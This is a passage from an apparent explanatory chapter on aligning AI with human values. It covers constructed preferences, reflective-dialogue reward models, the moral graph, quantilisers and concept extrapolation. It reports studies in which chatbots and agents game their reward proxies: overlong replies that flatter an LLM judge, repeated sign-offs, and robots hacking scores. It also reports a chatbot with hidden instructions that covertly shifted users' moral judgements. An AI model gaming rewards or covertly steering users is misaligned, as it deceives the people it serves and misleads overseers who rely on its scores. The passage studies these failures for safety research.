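Armstrong keeps his questions short so that the questioner has little influence on the answer. Some researchers do nearly the opposite by having a language model question people at length about their values and invite them to change their minds, then using the conversation as a reward model. The argument for this relies on the psychological finding that people often form their preferences when asked, so there may be no existing answer for a cautious questioner to protect.

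### Preferences that people construct when asked

Survey designers usually assume that people already hold definite opinions and that careful questions will reveal them. *Knowing What You Want* (2011) calls this an article of faith among people who study values and choice. Psychologists began to doubt it when they found that asking about the same preference in two ways could produce opposite answers.

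Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, describes an experiment that he and Sarah Lichtenstein ran on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. Participants considered two bets, with chips worth 25 cents each:

| Bet | Winning | Losing |
|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips | 1 chance in 12 of losing 24 chips |
| Long shot | 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips | 10 chances in 12 of losing 5 chips |

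Both bets gain 9 chips on average, and participants chose each about equally often. But when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they priced the long shot higher about 88 per cent of the time. Even among those who had chosen the safer bet, 87 per cent put a higher price on the long shot.

People pricing a bet focus on the sums at stake, because a price is itself a sum of money, while people choosing between bets give more weight to the chances of winning. Economists suspected a flaw in the experiment and repeated it with stronger incentives and tighter controls, but the reversals persisted. Others finally eliminated them in markets where people traded repeatedly, got feedback and paid heavily for being inconsistent, but people rarely get that kind of training on moral questions.

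Reversals also occur when the options are less trivial than casino chips. In another experiment that Slovic describes, people tended to choose cleaner air over a better computer but to put a higher monetary value on the computer. About 41 per cent of participants reversed their preference in this way.

Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, conclude that people cannot know what they want in every possible situation and have to construct specific preferences from more basic values. People do this using whatever cues they find, some of which may be manipulative. If this is right, a questioner can't avoid providing cues, but can choose which ones. Slovic quotes a proposal that designers of environmental surveys should act as "architects" of a defensible answer rather than "archaeologists" who dig one up.

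But "constructed" can mean several things. *Values and preferences* points out that if it only means sensitive to context, all preferences are constructed, because context influences nearly every judgement. Context sensitivity alone wouldn't show that people have no stable values. The gamblers presumably never doubted that winning 79 chips is better than winning 12, but the question changed how much weight they gave to the size of a prize compared with the chance of winning it.

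Newer evidence comes from the kind of task that produces data for reward models. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to pick the better of two chatbot responses and then explain their choice. Four times per person, the explanation page secretly presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants detected only 9 per cent of these swaps. One participant picked a sensible account of why Lucifer is called the morning star, but after the swap praised the other response as specific and accurate, though it said that Lucifer is a planet.

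Inattention probably explains part of this result, since the texts were unfamiliar and the page didn't show the two responses side by side. Some explanations matched the original choice, so those participants seem to have remembered something of it. Wu suggests having people state their criteria before they choose, which is close to what reflective dialogue does. But the experiment also shows that people can give a fluent reason for a preference they never expressed, which is a risk for reflective dialogue.

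### How the dialogue becomes a reward model

Blair and colleagues built a system that leads one person through a conversation about one value. In their first study the value was respect, and the examples were short recordings of the apple-gathering agent. The system works as follows:

1. It groups the recordings by similarity and shows the user the most typical one from each group, so that a few examples cover a wide range of behaviour.
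2. The user explains whether the agent is respectful in each example, and why.
3. A language model, GPT-3.5, reads these explanations. It guesses which features the user is relying on and suggests others that they could consider.
4. The user replies to each guess and suggestion, explaining why the feature does or doesn't matter. If this has changed their idea of respect, they go back and judge the examples again.
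5. The language model looks through a second set of recordings, finds the one it is least sure about, and asks the user to judge and explain it.
6. To judge any new behaviour, the language model reads the whole conversation together with a text description of the behaviour, and labels it respectful or disrespectful.

Suppose a woman says the agent was disrespectful because it took an apple from a neighbour's orchard. The language model might guess that she cares about boundaries, and ask whether it matters that this neighbour never moves and so will never pick the apple. She may not have thought of that. She can decide that it doesn't matter, or she can decide that taking unused apples is acceptable and revise her earlier judgements.

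In the fifth step, the system measures uncertainty by comparing the probabilities that the language model gives to the two labels:

*U* = 1 − |*p*(respectful) − *p*(disrespectful)|

If the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05, *U* is 0.1, and asking about that recording would probably reveal little. If they are 0.55 and 0.45, *U* is 0.9. In the full design, the questions continue until the highest remaining *U* falls below a chosen threshold. To save time, the studies used only one round of revision and one round of questions about uncertain cases.

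The final label is the reward, with 1 for respectful and 0 for disrespectful. Developers train an ordinary reward model on many people's choices, but here the language model is not retrained, and only the text of the conversation adapts it to the user. A few examples are therefore enough to make a separate reward model for each person. The study of respect used four per participant, and a second study, about driving, used six.

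### What the two studies found

The first study involved 21 people at the University of Waterloo, more than half of whom knew little about reinforcement learning. They talked with the system for 16 minutes on average and then labelled the same 50 scenarios. In the second study, nine people considered dilemmas in which a driverless car must stay on course or swerve, and each choice puts different people or animals at risk.

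Blair and colleagues tested each reward model on 20 unseen scenarios. They compared it with a version that used examples selected in the same way, with explanations, but no reflective dialogue. They also trained small neural networks on plain labels.

| | Respect (21 people) | Driving (9 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model with reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Reward model without reflective dialogue | 59% | 53% |
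| Network trained on 30 of the person's own labels | 59% | 79% |
| Network trained on 30 labels from each participant | 48% | 77% |
| Agreement between participants (κ) | 0.336 | 0.460 |

The driving figures are ordinary accuracy, but the respect figures are balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on behaviour the participant called respectful and behaviour they called disrespectful. A model that guesses at random therefore scores 50 per cent even if one label is much more common. The dialogue doubled the reward model's advantage over guessing on this measure, from 9 percentage points to 18. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the improvement runs from 5 to 13 points, with *p* = .002.

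The resulting reward model was still wrong about a third of the time. Some of this error may be unavoidable because people are inconsistent. If these participants were as inconsistent as those whom Boerstler and colleagues asked about difficult kidney cases, even a perfect model of their usual answers would be right only about 87 per cent of the time. The reward model's accuracy was nearly 20 points below that.

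The statistic κ (kappa) is 1 if people agree completely and 0 if they agree no more than chance would predict. If chance alone would make two people agree half the time, a κ of 0.336 means that they agree on about 67 per cent of scenarios. Differences in how participants judged respect may explain the low agreement. In the conversations, they used 12 different features, and only one pair used exactly the same set. One person considered only whether the agent stayed in its own quarter of the grid, while three others used seven features each, sometimes with rules about when each one applied. A network trained on everybody's labels did no better than guessing, which supports Blair and colleagues' argument for giving each person a separate reward model.

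The driving study gives the dialogue less support. The 12-point improvement comes from only nine people, with a confidence interval of 4 to 27 points and *p* = .05. Plain labels also worked much better. The networks had an easier task in one respect, since they received each dilemma as 26 numbers describing the relevant facts. Participants also mostly cared about the same two things, minimising casualties and obeying traffic rules, so there was less for a conversation to uncover.

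Reflective dialogue looks less efficient than supervised learning if one counts participants' time, though Blair and colleagues call it more efficient because it needs fewer examples. In the driving study, people took just under 12 minutes to label 50 scenarios, so 30 labels would take about 7. The dialogue took over 18 minutes and produced a less accurate reward model. For respect, 30 labels would take about 8 minutes and the dialogue took 16, but its reward model was 9 points more accurate. The extra time seems worthwhile when people's ideas of a value differ and are hard to infer from their labels.

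### Clarifying a value or changing it

In interviews after the conversation, several participants said that the system's suggestions had led them to reconsider or expand their definitions of respect. Blair and colleagues take this as a sign that reflection was working, in line with research suggesting that people report their preferences better after thinking about them. But participants could have said the same things if the system had talked them into its own ideas.

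The accuracy figures can't distinguish between these explanations because participants labelled the test scenarios after the dialogue. Suppose the woman had no view about neighbours who never move, adopted one because the language model mentioned them, and then labelled the scenarios accordingly. The reward model given the conversation would predict her labels well, while the version without it would lack the new feature and get some wrong. The dialogue would appear to improve accuracy even if the suggestion had been arbitrary.

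Some of the evidence suggests that the system didn't strongly steer participants. Only 7 of the 21 revised their judgements, and at least one kept their original view throughout. Participants still disagreed afterwards, so the system didn't push them all towards a single definition of respect. But it made different suggestions to different people, so it could have steered them in different directions.

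A better test would have people label some scenarios both before and after the dialogue. Some participants could get suggestions based on their own explanations, and others could get suggestions picked at random. If random suggestions raised accuracy just as much, the gain would come from people adopting whatever the system mentioned. Asking everyone again a month later would show whether the new definitions lasted, though that wouldn't prove they were improvements.

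Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, studied deliberate steering. Their 53 participants used a nine-point scale to rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a poorly performing relative. They then discussed four acts with a chatbot that had hidden instructions to lower ratings above the midpoint and raise those below it, and four others with a neutral chatbot.

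Where the chatbot argued for a stricter view, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. Where it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and to 6.8 after two weeks. Ratings of the acts discussed with the neutral chatbot didn't change significantly. Participants found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing, which Teng and colleagues take as a sign that participants didn't notice the influence.

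Because the chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, some of the shift could be regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme answers to become less extreme when people answer again. The neutral conversations are a poor check on this because ratings in that condition started near the middle, but Teng and colleagues report further analyses that exclude this explanation. Participants' views on how severely to punish the wrongdoers shifted only slightly and inconsistently, so the chatbot may have changed how they used the scale more than what they would do.

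Unlike Blair and colleagues' system, the chatbot in this experiment was trying to persuade people. The experiment still shows that a short conversation can shift moral judgements in either direction, and that people may not notice. If they don't, asking users whether they felt manipulated isn't a sufficient safeguard.

The philosopher Douglas MacLean raises a similar problem in medicine, which Slovic reports. Under the usual ideal of informed consent, a doctor provides information and the patient decides. But if patients construct their preferences during the consultation, the doctor helps construct the preference that is supposed to authorise the treatment. MacLean concludes that doctors should do this consciously, in a longer, more interactive conversation, without dominating the patient. He gives no simple rule for telling help from domination, and developers of reflective dialogues don't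 have one either.

### The moral graph

Blair and colleagues give each person a separate reward model, but a chatbot that millions of people use needs a way to combine their values. For *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman interviewed 500 people, chosen to represent Americans by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three difficult requests to a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl says she is considering an abortion and asks what to do.

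GPT-4 interviewed people to find the values behind their opinions. Klingefjord and colleagues define values as criteria that people use to make choices and that matter to them for more than practical reasons. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend may check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate conversation. Only the second criterion is a value, because it reflects something the person cherishes.

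If a participant answered with a slogan, GPT-4 asked what good thing the slogan was meant to protect. It could also ask about a time the participant had lived by that value or somebody they admired for it. It then wrote a "values card" with a title, a short summary and a list of what to pay attention to. Participants could edit the card until they were satisfied, and 97 per cent ended up with one.

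This can remove some apparent conflicts, such as the one between "pro-choice" and "follow the religious leader". One participant's card might direct the chatbot to help the girl make her own choice, and another's might direct it to help her find people with more experience of life, but a single reply can do both.

Participants next judged which values were wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues call one value wiser than another in a given context if a person who learns to choose by the first no longer needs the second. The first might express more clearly what was important about the second, or balance it against something else that matters. GPT-4 wrote short stories about people who moved from one value to another, and each participant read three and said whether the character had become wiser. If a majority agreed, the two values were linked in a network called the moral graph.

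The method ranks the values in each context with PageRank, the algorithm that Google first used to rank web pages. A value scores highly if people judge it wiser than other high-scoring values. For example, participants thought it wiser to help users put their own understanding into words than to give them a bulleted list of viewpoints. If they judged a third value wiser still, PageRank with its usual settings would give that value about 47 per cent of the total score, helping users put their understanding into words 34 per cent, and giving them a list 18 per cent, although nobody had compared the third value with giving a list.

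The process took a median of 15 minutes and produced 85 distinct values and 100 links. About 89 per cent of participants felt well represented, and 89 per cent thought their own value had ended up in a fair position, after seeing a neighbouring value that others judged wiser and one judged less wise. "Informed autonomy", the value most often expressed by women who had considered an abortion, rose in the ranking as more people took part, but slipped slightly in a simple count of votes. This suggests that the method can give weight to relevant experience without anyone appointing experts, though the evidence comes from a single value in a single scenario.

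The approval ratings are good evidence that people found the process acceptable, but weaker evidence that the cards were accurate. GPT-4 wrote the cards, and people may readily accept a thoughtful and well-written statement of their values, just as Wu's participants defended responses they had rejected. Klingefjord and colleagues also found that participants were as likely to approve of a card from a different scenario (38.3 per cent) as one from their own (38.2 per cent). They conclude that the values carry over to new situations, but some cards may also be so agreeable that they seem wise in any situation.

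The stories are a more serious problem, because GPT-4 wrote them to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and participants then judged whether it was one. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model's biases could affect the results, and that nobody yet knows how far a convincing story can sway people. PageRank could magnify the effect, because one persuasive story at the end of a chain can lift a value above all the values before it.

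The graph contained only one small cycle, in which participants' judgements led from one value back to itself. Klingefjord and colleagues see the lack of cycles as a sign of coherence. But if GPT-4 consistently preferred some values to others and wrote its stories accordingly, the graph would also contain few cycles. Writing a story for each direction between two values would help to distinguish these explanations. If most readers of one story thought a character became wiser by moving from the first value to the second, and most readers of the other thought the same about the reverse move, their judgements would depend on the stories rather than the values.

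### Later proposals

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) develop the ideas behind the moral graph into a general programme. They argue that a ranking of preferences leaves out why people hold them, and that plain text, such as a list of principles for a chatbot, puts no limits on what counts as a value. They recommend "thick models of value", which record how values relate to one another and what justifies them.

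Their criticism of plain text applies to reflective dialogue. After a long conversation with an AI system, it is hard to tell what users would have said themselves from what they accepted when the system suggested it. A satisfied user may have had help in expressing a value or may have been subtly manipulated. Blair and colleagues' reward model is a language model that takes this kind of conversation as input. The values cards have more structure, which helps to exclude slogans but not GPT-4's suggestions, since these can have the right structure too.

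Edelman and colleagues propose counting a change of values as an improvement only if it can be justified step by step. For example, the new value might correct an error or omission in the old one. It might also explain when each of two conflicting values should take priority, as respect for one's listener can explain when to be honest and when to be tactful. The woman in the apple example could meet this standard by saying she had not considered whether anyone would use the apples.

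This requirement is useful because it gives other people something to examine. But people who have been talked into something can usually name a consideration they had overlooked, so the requirement won't catch every case of steering. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

In *Co-Constructing Alignment*, Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026) propose that people shape a system's values while they use it. They asked 12 researchers to keep diaries of moments when a language model's response didn't fit the situation, then ran four workshops of about three hours each on what had gone wrong. Participants identified values at risk, such as research integrity, and designed controls for adjusting the model. Some treated refusing to use the model as a way of responding to these problems. Arzberger and colleagues didn't build a reward model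 or measure whether the participants' proposals would work. But their approach starts from behaviour that users objected to in practice, whereas the conversations about apples used examples that the researchers had prepared.

### Whether the reward models withstand optimisation

Blair and colleagues measured how well their reward models evaluated ordinary scenarios, but they did not train an agent to earn the reward and then ask participants about its behaviour. Klingefjord and colleagues also left training to future work. So neither study tested whether reflection makes proxy divergence less likely, and no published experiment seems to have tested this for a reward model built from reflective dialogue.

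Accuracy on ordinary cases is a poor substitute for such a test. Suppose only 20 per cent of the agent's possible behaviours are respectful, and the reward model correctly classifies 68 per cent of the respectful ones and 68 per cent of the others. About 35 per cent of the behaviours it approves will be respectful, compared with 20 per cent if behaviours were chosen at random. But the agent in this environment also earns rewards for apples, so training would favour whichever approved behaviour collects the most, which could easily be a theft that the reward model has failed to recognise.

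Wu comes closer to the necessary test. He swapped the labels on some comparisons in a standard data set and trained reward models on the results. In the smaller of two models, accuracy stayed above 61 per cent with up to 30 per cent of labels swapped, although the average difference between the scores of better and worse responses had halved once about 16 per cent were swapped. Swaps did far more damage on pairs of similar quality, which are also the pairs people are likely to be unsure about.

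He then had a chatbot write 64 responses to each of 200 requests, let each damaged reward model pick the one it rated highest, and scored the picks with an undamaged model. The more labels he had swapped, the less the selection improved the responses. With half the labels swapped, selection didn't improve the responses at all, but the damaged model's own scores still rose as it chose from more of them. The lack of improvement is unsurprising, because labels that are wrong half the time carry no information. The intermediate cases are more worrying, because a developer who checked only accuracy might not notice the damage.

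In this experiment, selection became useless rather than harmful, and there was no reflective dialogue. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) reports something closer to proxy divergence. A chatbot trained against a language model acting as judge learned to produce very long replies, needless reassurance and word-for-word repetition of earlier turns, which the judge overrated. The researchers filtered out some of these tricks and added a reward based on length, but new tricks appeared. A stronger judge was harder to exploit but too expensive to use in training. Blair and colleagues' reward model is also a language model acting as judge, and they warn that consulting it throughout a large training run could be too expensive. They suggest having the language model write a reward function in code, which would be cheaper but less flexible.

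Asking users to reflect on why they liked a reply could help. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes chatbots trained partly on a prediction of which messages would receive a "Love" reaction. Under strong optimisation, one chatbot began to overuse phrases such as "bye, sending love!", and sometimes repeated "bye" several times. The share of its responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72 to 2.8 per cent. A moderately optimised version reached 2.0 per cent without the repetition. A user explaining why she loved a message would be unlikely to mention that it said goodbye. A reward model given her explanation might therefore give the phrase no credit, if it could apply her reasons to replies very different from those she had discussed.

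Klingefjord and colleagues make a similar claim for the moral graph. Each value applies only in a certain context, and the context changes during a conversation, so a system is less likely to pursue a single value to an extreme. This is a real limit, though they accept that over-optimisation could still happen within a context. They also think the graph's values are closer to what people really care about than preferences or goals are, but their study didn't test this.

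They also hope that a superintelligent system could add new values to the graph and that people could check each step. People would presumably do this as they did in the study, by reading a story and saying whether the change was wise. A persuasive writer could sway this check more easily than any other part of the method, and a superintelligent system would be far more persuasive than GPT-4. They concede that the graph may do poorly in situations very different from any that people have faced.

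An adequate experiment would train agents against reward models made with and without reflective dialogue, increasing the optimisation pressure in stages. At each stage, the dialogue participants would judge the agents' behaviour without knowing which reward model had produced it. The researchers could then plot approval against reward, as Gao and colleagues did with their gold model. The timing of the judgements would also matter, because optimised behaviour may be so strange that participants have no settled view of it. The natural response would be another reflective conversation, but if participants then approved of behaviour that had first disturbed them, the researchers would have to determine whether they had learned something or the system had merely persuaded them.

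## Limiting optimisation where values are unclear

Nobody can ask people about every situation a powerful optimiser might bring about. Designers can instead make an AI system avoid situations that people can't yet judge, or make it optimise less hard so that it rarely reaches those situations. People then need to settle fewer strange cases in advance.

### A default penalty for doubtful situations

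Armstrong would have the system automatically penalise situations where the connotations of a strong preference no longer fit together, as with the willing slaves. The system would then treat such a situation as bad unless the person's other preferences outweighed the penalty. In *By default, avoid ambiguous distant situations*, he explains that preferences usually weaken in these situations because some of the connotations behind them have disappeared or reversed. Without a penalty, a dislike of slavery might count for so little among willing slaves that a small gain in something else could outweigh it.

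The person may have no such preference for caution, so Armstrong accepts that the rule partly overrides them. He thinks people should be prudent when defining their values and save any recklessness for acting on them.

One commenter argued that the rule follows from uncertainty and needn't be assumed separately. Because of the optimizer's curse, a system is likely to bring about a strange situation that it badly overrates, whereas if it underrates one, people only miss an opportunity. So when it is unsure how good a situation is, it should guess low. Armstrong called this an interesting take and said four years later that he agreed.

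Suppose a system compares a familiar plan, which it knows to be worth 6, with a million strange plans that are all worth 0. Its estimates for the strange plans have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2. The best-looking strange plan will seem worth nearly 10, so the system will choose it and gain nothing. If the system first subtracts five standard deviations, or 10, from its estimate for each strange plan, the best of them will seem worth about 0, and it will choose the familiar plan. But it would usually also reject a strange plan that was really worth 12.

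*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies this kind of pessimism to best-of-*n* sampling. Its analysis assumes that the proxy matches the true reward on a few features of a response but may differ from it without limit on others. A high score that depends on those other features is not evidence of quality, so it makes sense to lower it.

The commenter added that the penalty is unnecessary if the system tracks a range of possible values for each situation instead of a single estimate. That seems right if the verdict is unclear because people don't know their own values. But if a concept is imprecise, there may be no true value for the system to overestimate. Armstrong may have conceded too much, because his original rule still applies in that case. It depends on whether the connotations fit together and doesn't require an error.

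Another commenter worried that the rule favours the status quo. People who already lived in a strange world might refuse to exchange it for ours, so it is unclear why our starting point should count for more. At the extreme, the rule might permit only changes that make nobody worse off. Armstrong replied that the rule protects people's present values but lets the world change. Once those values are settled, the system can make changes that involve losses if the overall gain is large enough.

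This answers the worry about blocking useful change, but it doesn't explain why today's values deserve protection. Armstrong aims to capture what a particular person values at a particular time, and he leaves for later the decision about how much those values may change. The same penalty would have protected the prejudices of 1800, unless people then had been willing to revise them on reflection.

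### Quantilisers

The default penalty works only if the system recognises doubtful situations. A quantiliser doesn't need to, because it limits how much more likely any action can become than it was in ordinary behaviour. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes the idea, which comes from MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor.

A quantiliser starts with a base distribution, which gives the probability of each possible action, for example the probability that a person would take it. It ranks the actions by proxy score and picks at random from the top fraction *q*, keeping their relative probabilities the same. If *q* is 1, it imitates the base distribution. As *q* approaches zero, it comes closer to always taking the highest-scoring action with a nonzero probability in the base distribution.

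Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out the property on which its safety depends. Let *D*(*a*) be the base probability of action *a*, and *Q*(*a*) the probability that the quantiliser takes it. The actions in the top fraction have a total base probability of *q*. To make their probabilities add up to one, the quantiliser divides each of them by *q*, and it never takes any other action. So for every action,

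*Q*(*a*) ≤ *D*(*a*) / *q*

Now let *c*(*a*) be the action's hidden cost, meaning harm that the proxy leaves out. If this is never negative, multiplying both sides by *c*(*a*) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ *Q*(*a*) *c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) × Σ *D*(*a*) *c*(*a*)

The quantiliser's expected hidden cost is therefore at most 1/*q* times that of ordinary behaviour.

Suppose there are 1,000 ways to trade on the stock market, and one of them would cause a crash that costs a billion dollars. Someone who picked one at random would cause an expected loss of a million dollars. In the worst case, the strategy that causes the crash also makes the most profit, so a maximiser would certainly choose it. A quantiliser that picks at random from the most profitable 10 per cent would choose it one time in 100, for an expected loss of 10 million dollars. One that picks from the top 1 per cent would choose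 it one time in ten, for an expected loss of 100 million.

A quantiliser's limit is stricter than the drift penalty used in training chatbots. In the example illustrating Kwa and colleagues' theorem, a model could start giving a vastly overrated reply once in 100,000 times instead of once in a trillion, and the penalty would barely increase. A quantiliser that picks from the top 1 per cent could give that reply at most once in ten billion times.

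Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same limit on hidden costs gets a better proxy score. The intuition, given in *when to use quantilization*, is that if a strategy makes some action far more likely than it was in the base distribution, that action might carry all the hidden cost.

### How hard to select

The bound doesn't settle which *q* to use. Suppose the proxy scores of ordinary actions range evenly from 0 to 100. Subtracting the largest possible expected hidden cost from the average proxy score gives a value that the quantiliser is guaranteed to reach on average:

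| Actions to choose from | Average proxy score | Guaranteed value if ordinary hidden cost averages 1 | Guaranteed value if it averages 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50 | 49 | 40 |
| Top 50% | 75 | 73 | 55 |
| Top 10% | 95 | 85 | −5 |
| Top 2% | 99 | 49 | −401 |
| Top 1% | 99.5 | −0.5 | −900.5 |

If the hidden cost averages 1, the top 10 per cent is the best choice in the table. If it averages 10, the same choice could do more harm than good, and the top half is safer. A designer can measure the proxy score but cannot easily measure the hidden cost, because it consists of whatever the proxy left out.

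*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the level of risk as a knob that a designer will be tempted to keep turning. Performance seems to improve as the risk increases, until the system fails, possibly without warning. The Goldilocks' law from Marklund and colleagues doesn't help a designer find the right setting either.

*Embedded Agency* also raises the question of where a trusted base distribution would come from. If it comes from human behaviour, the obvious source, the bound only limits how much worse the quantiliser can be than the people it copies. If those people often make a mistake that scores too highly on the proxy, the quantiliser will make it more often than they do.

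*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) demonstrates a similar problem in a small mathematical model where the true reward of every output is known. The average true reward starts at about 0.31. One proxy overrates bad outputs that are rare at first. Selecting for that proxy raises the true reward to about 0.68, but stronger selection lowers it towards 0.1. A second proxy overrates a bad output that is already common, so the true reward falls from the start. Even a method that can optimise only up to a limit reduces the true reward to about 0.04, while the proxy score rises to 0.87.

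### When the guarantee fails

The bound assumes that the proxy may miss harms but never misses benefits. Suppose one ordinary action in a thousand saves 1,000 people, another one in a thousand kills 1,000, and the proxy ignores both effects. In ordinary behaviour, the effects cancel out on average. But if the harmful action has a high proxy score and the helpful one a low score, a quantiliser that picks at random from the top 10 per cent of actions will never take the helpful action. It will take the harmful one about once in 100 times, causing an average of ten deaths per action.

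Carey works out which strategy has the best guarantee under different assumptions. If hidden losses can be unlimited but hidden benefits can't, a quantiliser is best. If benefits can be unlimited but losses can't, the best strategy is either imitation or full optimisation. If both can be unlimited, only imitation offers any guarantee.

According to *When to use quantilization*, someone who gives an AI system a very general task should probably make the last assumption, because actions can have complicated effects far into the future. Quantilising suits narrower tasks where it is enough to do somewhat better than a human demonstrator. The demonstrator may forget to mention some kinds of failure, but shouldn't leave out mistakes they often make.

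Quantilisers also have difficulty with a long series of decisions. Suppose a disaster requires three unusual actions in a row, and people take each of them once in 1,000 times. Ordinary behaviour would then lead to the disaster once in a billion times. If a quantiliser makes each action ten times as likely, the disaster becomes a thousand times as likely. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilisers perform poorly in repeated games.

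A system with limited goals might also build a maximiser to do its work. MIRI answers that a quantiliser will rarely do this if doing so is very unlikely under the base distribution. If people would do it once in a million decisions, a quantiliser that picks from the top 1 per cent would do it at most once in 10,000. *Embedded Agency* still expresses doubt that a quantiliser would pass on its restraint to the systems it builds.

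### Tests of softer selection

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested a related method on models that control robots using images and written instructions. For each decision, a separate model scored 75 candidate actions. The system then picked one at random, with better chances for higher-scoring candidates, instead of always taking the highest-scoring one.

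Without any selection, the robots completed 43.8 per cent of tasks safely. Moderately soft selection raised this by about 8 or 9 percentage points, while very soft selection lost most of the gain because it used the scores too little. The paper calls the remedy modest, and no single setting was best for both completing tasks safely and avoiding safety violations under every type of scoring error.

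*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) examined similar hedging in chatbots, using up to 12,600 responses to each of 800 requests. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score eventually fell as the number of responses to choose from increased. The researchers could find the threshold at which the gold score was highest, but a developer without a gold score can't do this directly.

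Carey had earlier tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks with misleading proxies. In one, a car between two hills had to reach a finish line, but the proxy rewarded it for being further to the right. In another, a robot had to move forward, but the proxy rewarded it for leaning forward. The third was a pinball game where a player could score points by trapping the ball between two bumpers.

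Agents trained to maximise the proxy gamed it in all three tasks, and the quantilisers did better on the true measure. But imitating the human players worked somewhat better than quantilising in the car and pinball tasks. A quantiliser clearly beat imitation only in the robot task, and it had to select the top 1 per cent to do so. The theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball. These results favour limited over full optimisation, but they give less reason to prefer a quantiliser to simple imitation.

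### Keeping the usual features of a good outcome

A quantiliser based on human behaviour can't choose an action that people never take, even if it is an obvious improvement. Another proposal is to let the system use new methods as long as the outcomes resemble good outcomes people already know.

Suppose an AI system learns to treat cancer from records of operations, each scored by how few cancerous cells were left. It could copy the surgeons and use a scalpel. It could use a laser, which removes more of the cancer, or dissolve the patient in acid, which removes all of it. Both the laser and the acid are new and score well, so the score alone gives no reason to prefer the laser.

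The system could therefore look at what else usually accompanies a high score. Patients whose operations went well tend to survive for years and thank their surgeons. They also pay more tax and are more likely to develop dementia, because they live longer. If the system must remove more cancer while keeping all these features close to their usual pattern, it will reject the acid but can still use the laser.

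It might also try to preserve features that nobody wants. It could make sure that patients still had the usual pain and risk of dementia, and remind them to file their tax returns. People would have to explain which features matter and which may change, for example by telling the system that less pain is welcome or by describing an operation better than any in the records.

A system that is allowed to reduce pain still shouldn't try to minimise it. Freedom from pain usually goes with other parts of a good life, such as being able to work and see friends. A patient on enough drugs to be cheerful every waking moment may be free of pain but no longer able to do those things. The system would stop reducing pain once people with less pain started to lose these other parts of a good life. It would also begin with small changes, so that people could respond before it made larger ones.

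Patients and doctors can discuss this limit more easily than the fraction *q*, because they are more likely to have opinions about pain than about percentiles. But the limit depends on the list of features, which may leave out something important. If the limit is too strict, the system goes back to using the scalpel. The system may also describe its proposals in ways that make people more likely to approve them, even if nobody designed it to persuade.

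*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) offers a way for a robot to decide which features to ask about. A person's demonstrations may leave it unclear whether they don't care about a feature or had no occasion to show that they do. The researchers simulate robots that optimise some features and ignore others, and measure how much each feature varies when it is optimised and when it is ignored. The robot compares these measurements with the demonstrations to identify features whose importance is still unclear, and tells the person about them in ordinary language.

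### Forming several readings of a concept

In concept extrapolation, the system looks for several readings of a concept that all fit the cases it has seen, and asks people about a case where those readings give different answers. Armstrong gave an example on the AXRP podcast. Every picture of a smiling face has the word "happy" written on it, every picture of a face that isn't smiling has "sad", and the system is rewarded for the happy pictures. While the faces and words always match, the system doesn't need to distinguish between them. Once it can change the words, it could write "happy" on a face that isn't smiling. It should then recognise that the reward could be for either the smile or the word.

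A concept can have a huge number of possible readings, and new examples help to show which ones matter. In another of Armstrong's examples, the system learns from pictures of a zero above another zero, or a one above another one. People see two digits, but the system could rely on any curve in either of them. If a later picture has a zero above a one, the correct classification depends on whether the top or bottom digit counts. Different readings become important if the left and right halves of the digits don't match. The system can find these differences without labels for the new pictures.

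*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) tested the method on a video game in which an agent has to avoid obstacles and collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" fit the reward equally well. The researchers then put the coin in random places and gave no further rewards. A standard agent kept going right and collected the coin in 59.1 per cent of levels, mostly by accident, since moving right with random jumps and dips was enough to collect it in 55.5 per cent.

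The agent first explored 50 of the new levels and produced two interpretations of its reward. It could then show a person one picture for each interpretation and ask which was correct. After one answer and some further training, it collected the coin in 71.7 per cent of levels. A version that asked nobody and tried to satisfy both interpretations equally collected it in 65.4 per cent.

This result is encouraging, but the standard agent didn't practise in the new levels, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of finding the right reading. The algorithm is also proprietary, which makes the result harder for others to check. The question was easy too, because anybody who knows the game knows that the coin matters.

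Real values may be harder to identify. If a system learns from videos of happy people, the interpretation that best fits its data may be that it should produce more such videos. Armstrong strongly believes that a system with a good model of the world could also fairly easily find the interpretation that concerns real people's happiness, but he says he hasn't proved this.

Even when a system finds the right interpretations, people have to choose between them. Armstrong's favourite example of success is the principle that "all men are created equal", which people extended to votes for women after generations of argument. If an AI system had asked the people who signed the Declaration of Independence whether "men" included women, it might have locked in the narrower interpretation. In the case of willing slaves, people may be unable to choose, and the system would need a cautious default.

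Benjamin Plaut, a researcher at UC Berkeley, describes two general problems: how a system can detect that a situation is unfamiliar, and what it should do next. He suggests that it act cautiously, for example by asking for help. Researchers have studied detection extensively in image classification but less in systems that take actions, which he thinks pose the greatest risks.

### When to stop or change the proxy

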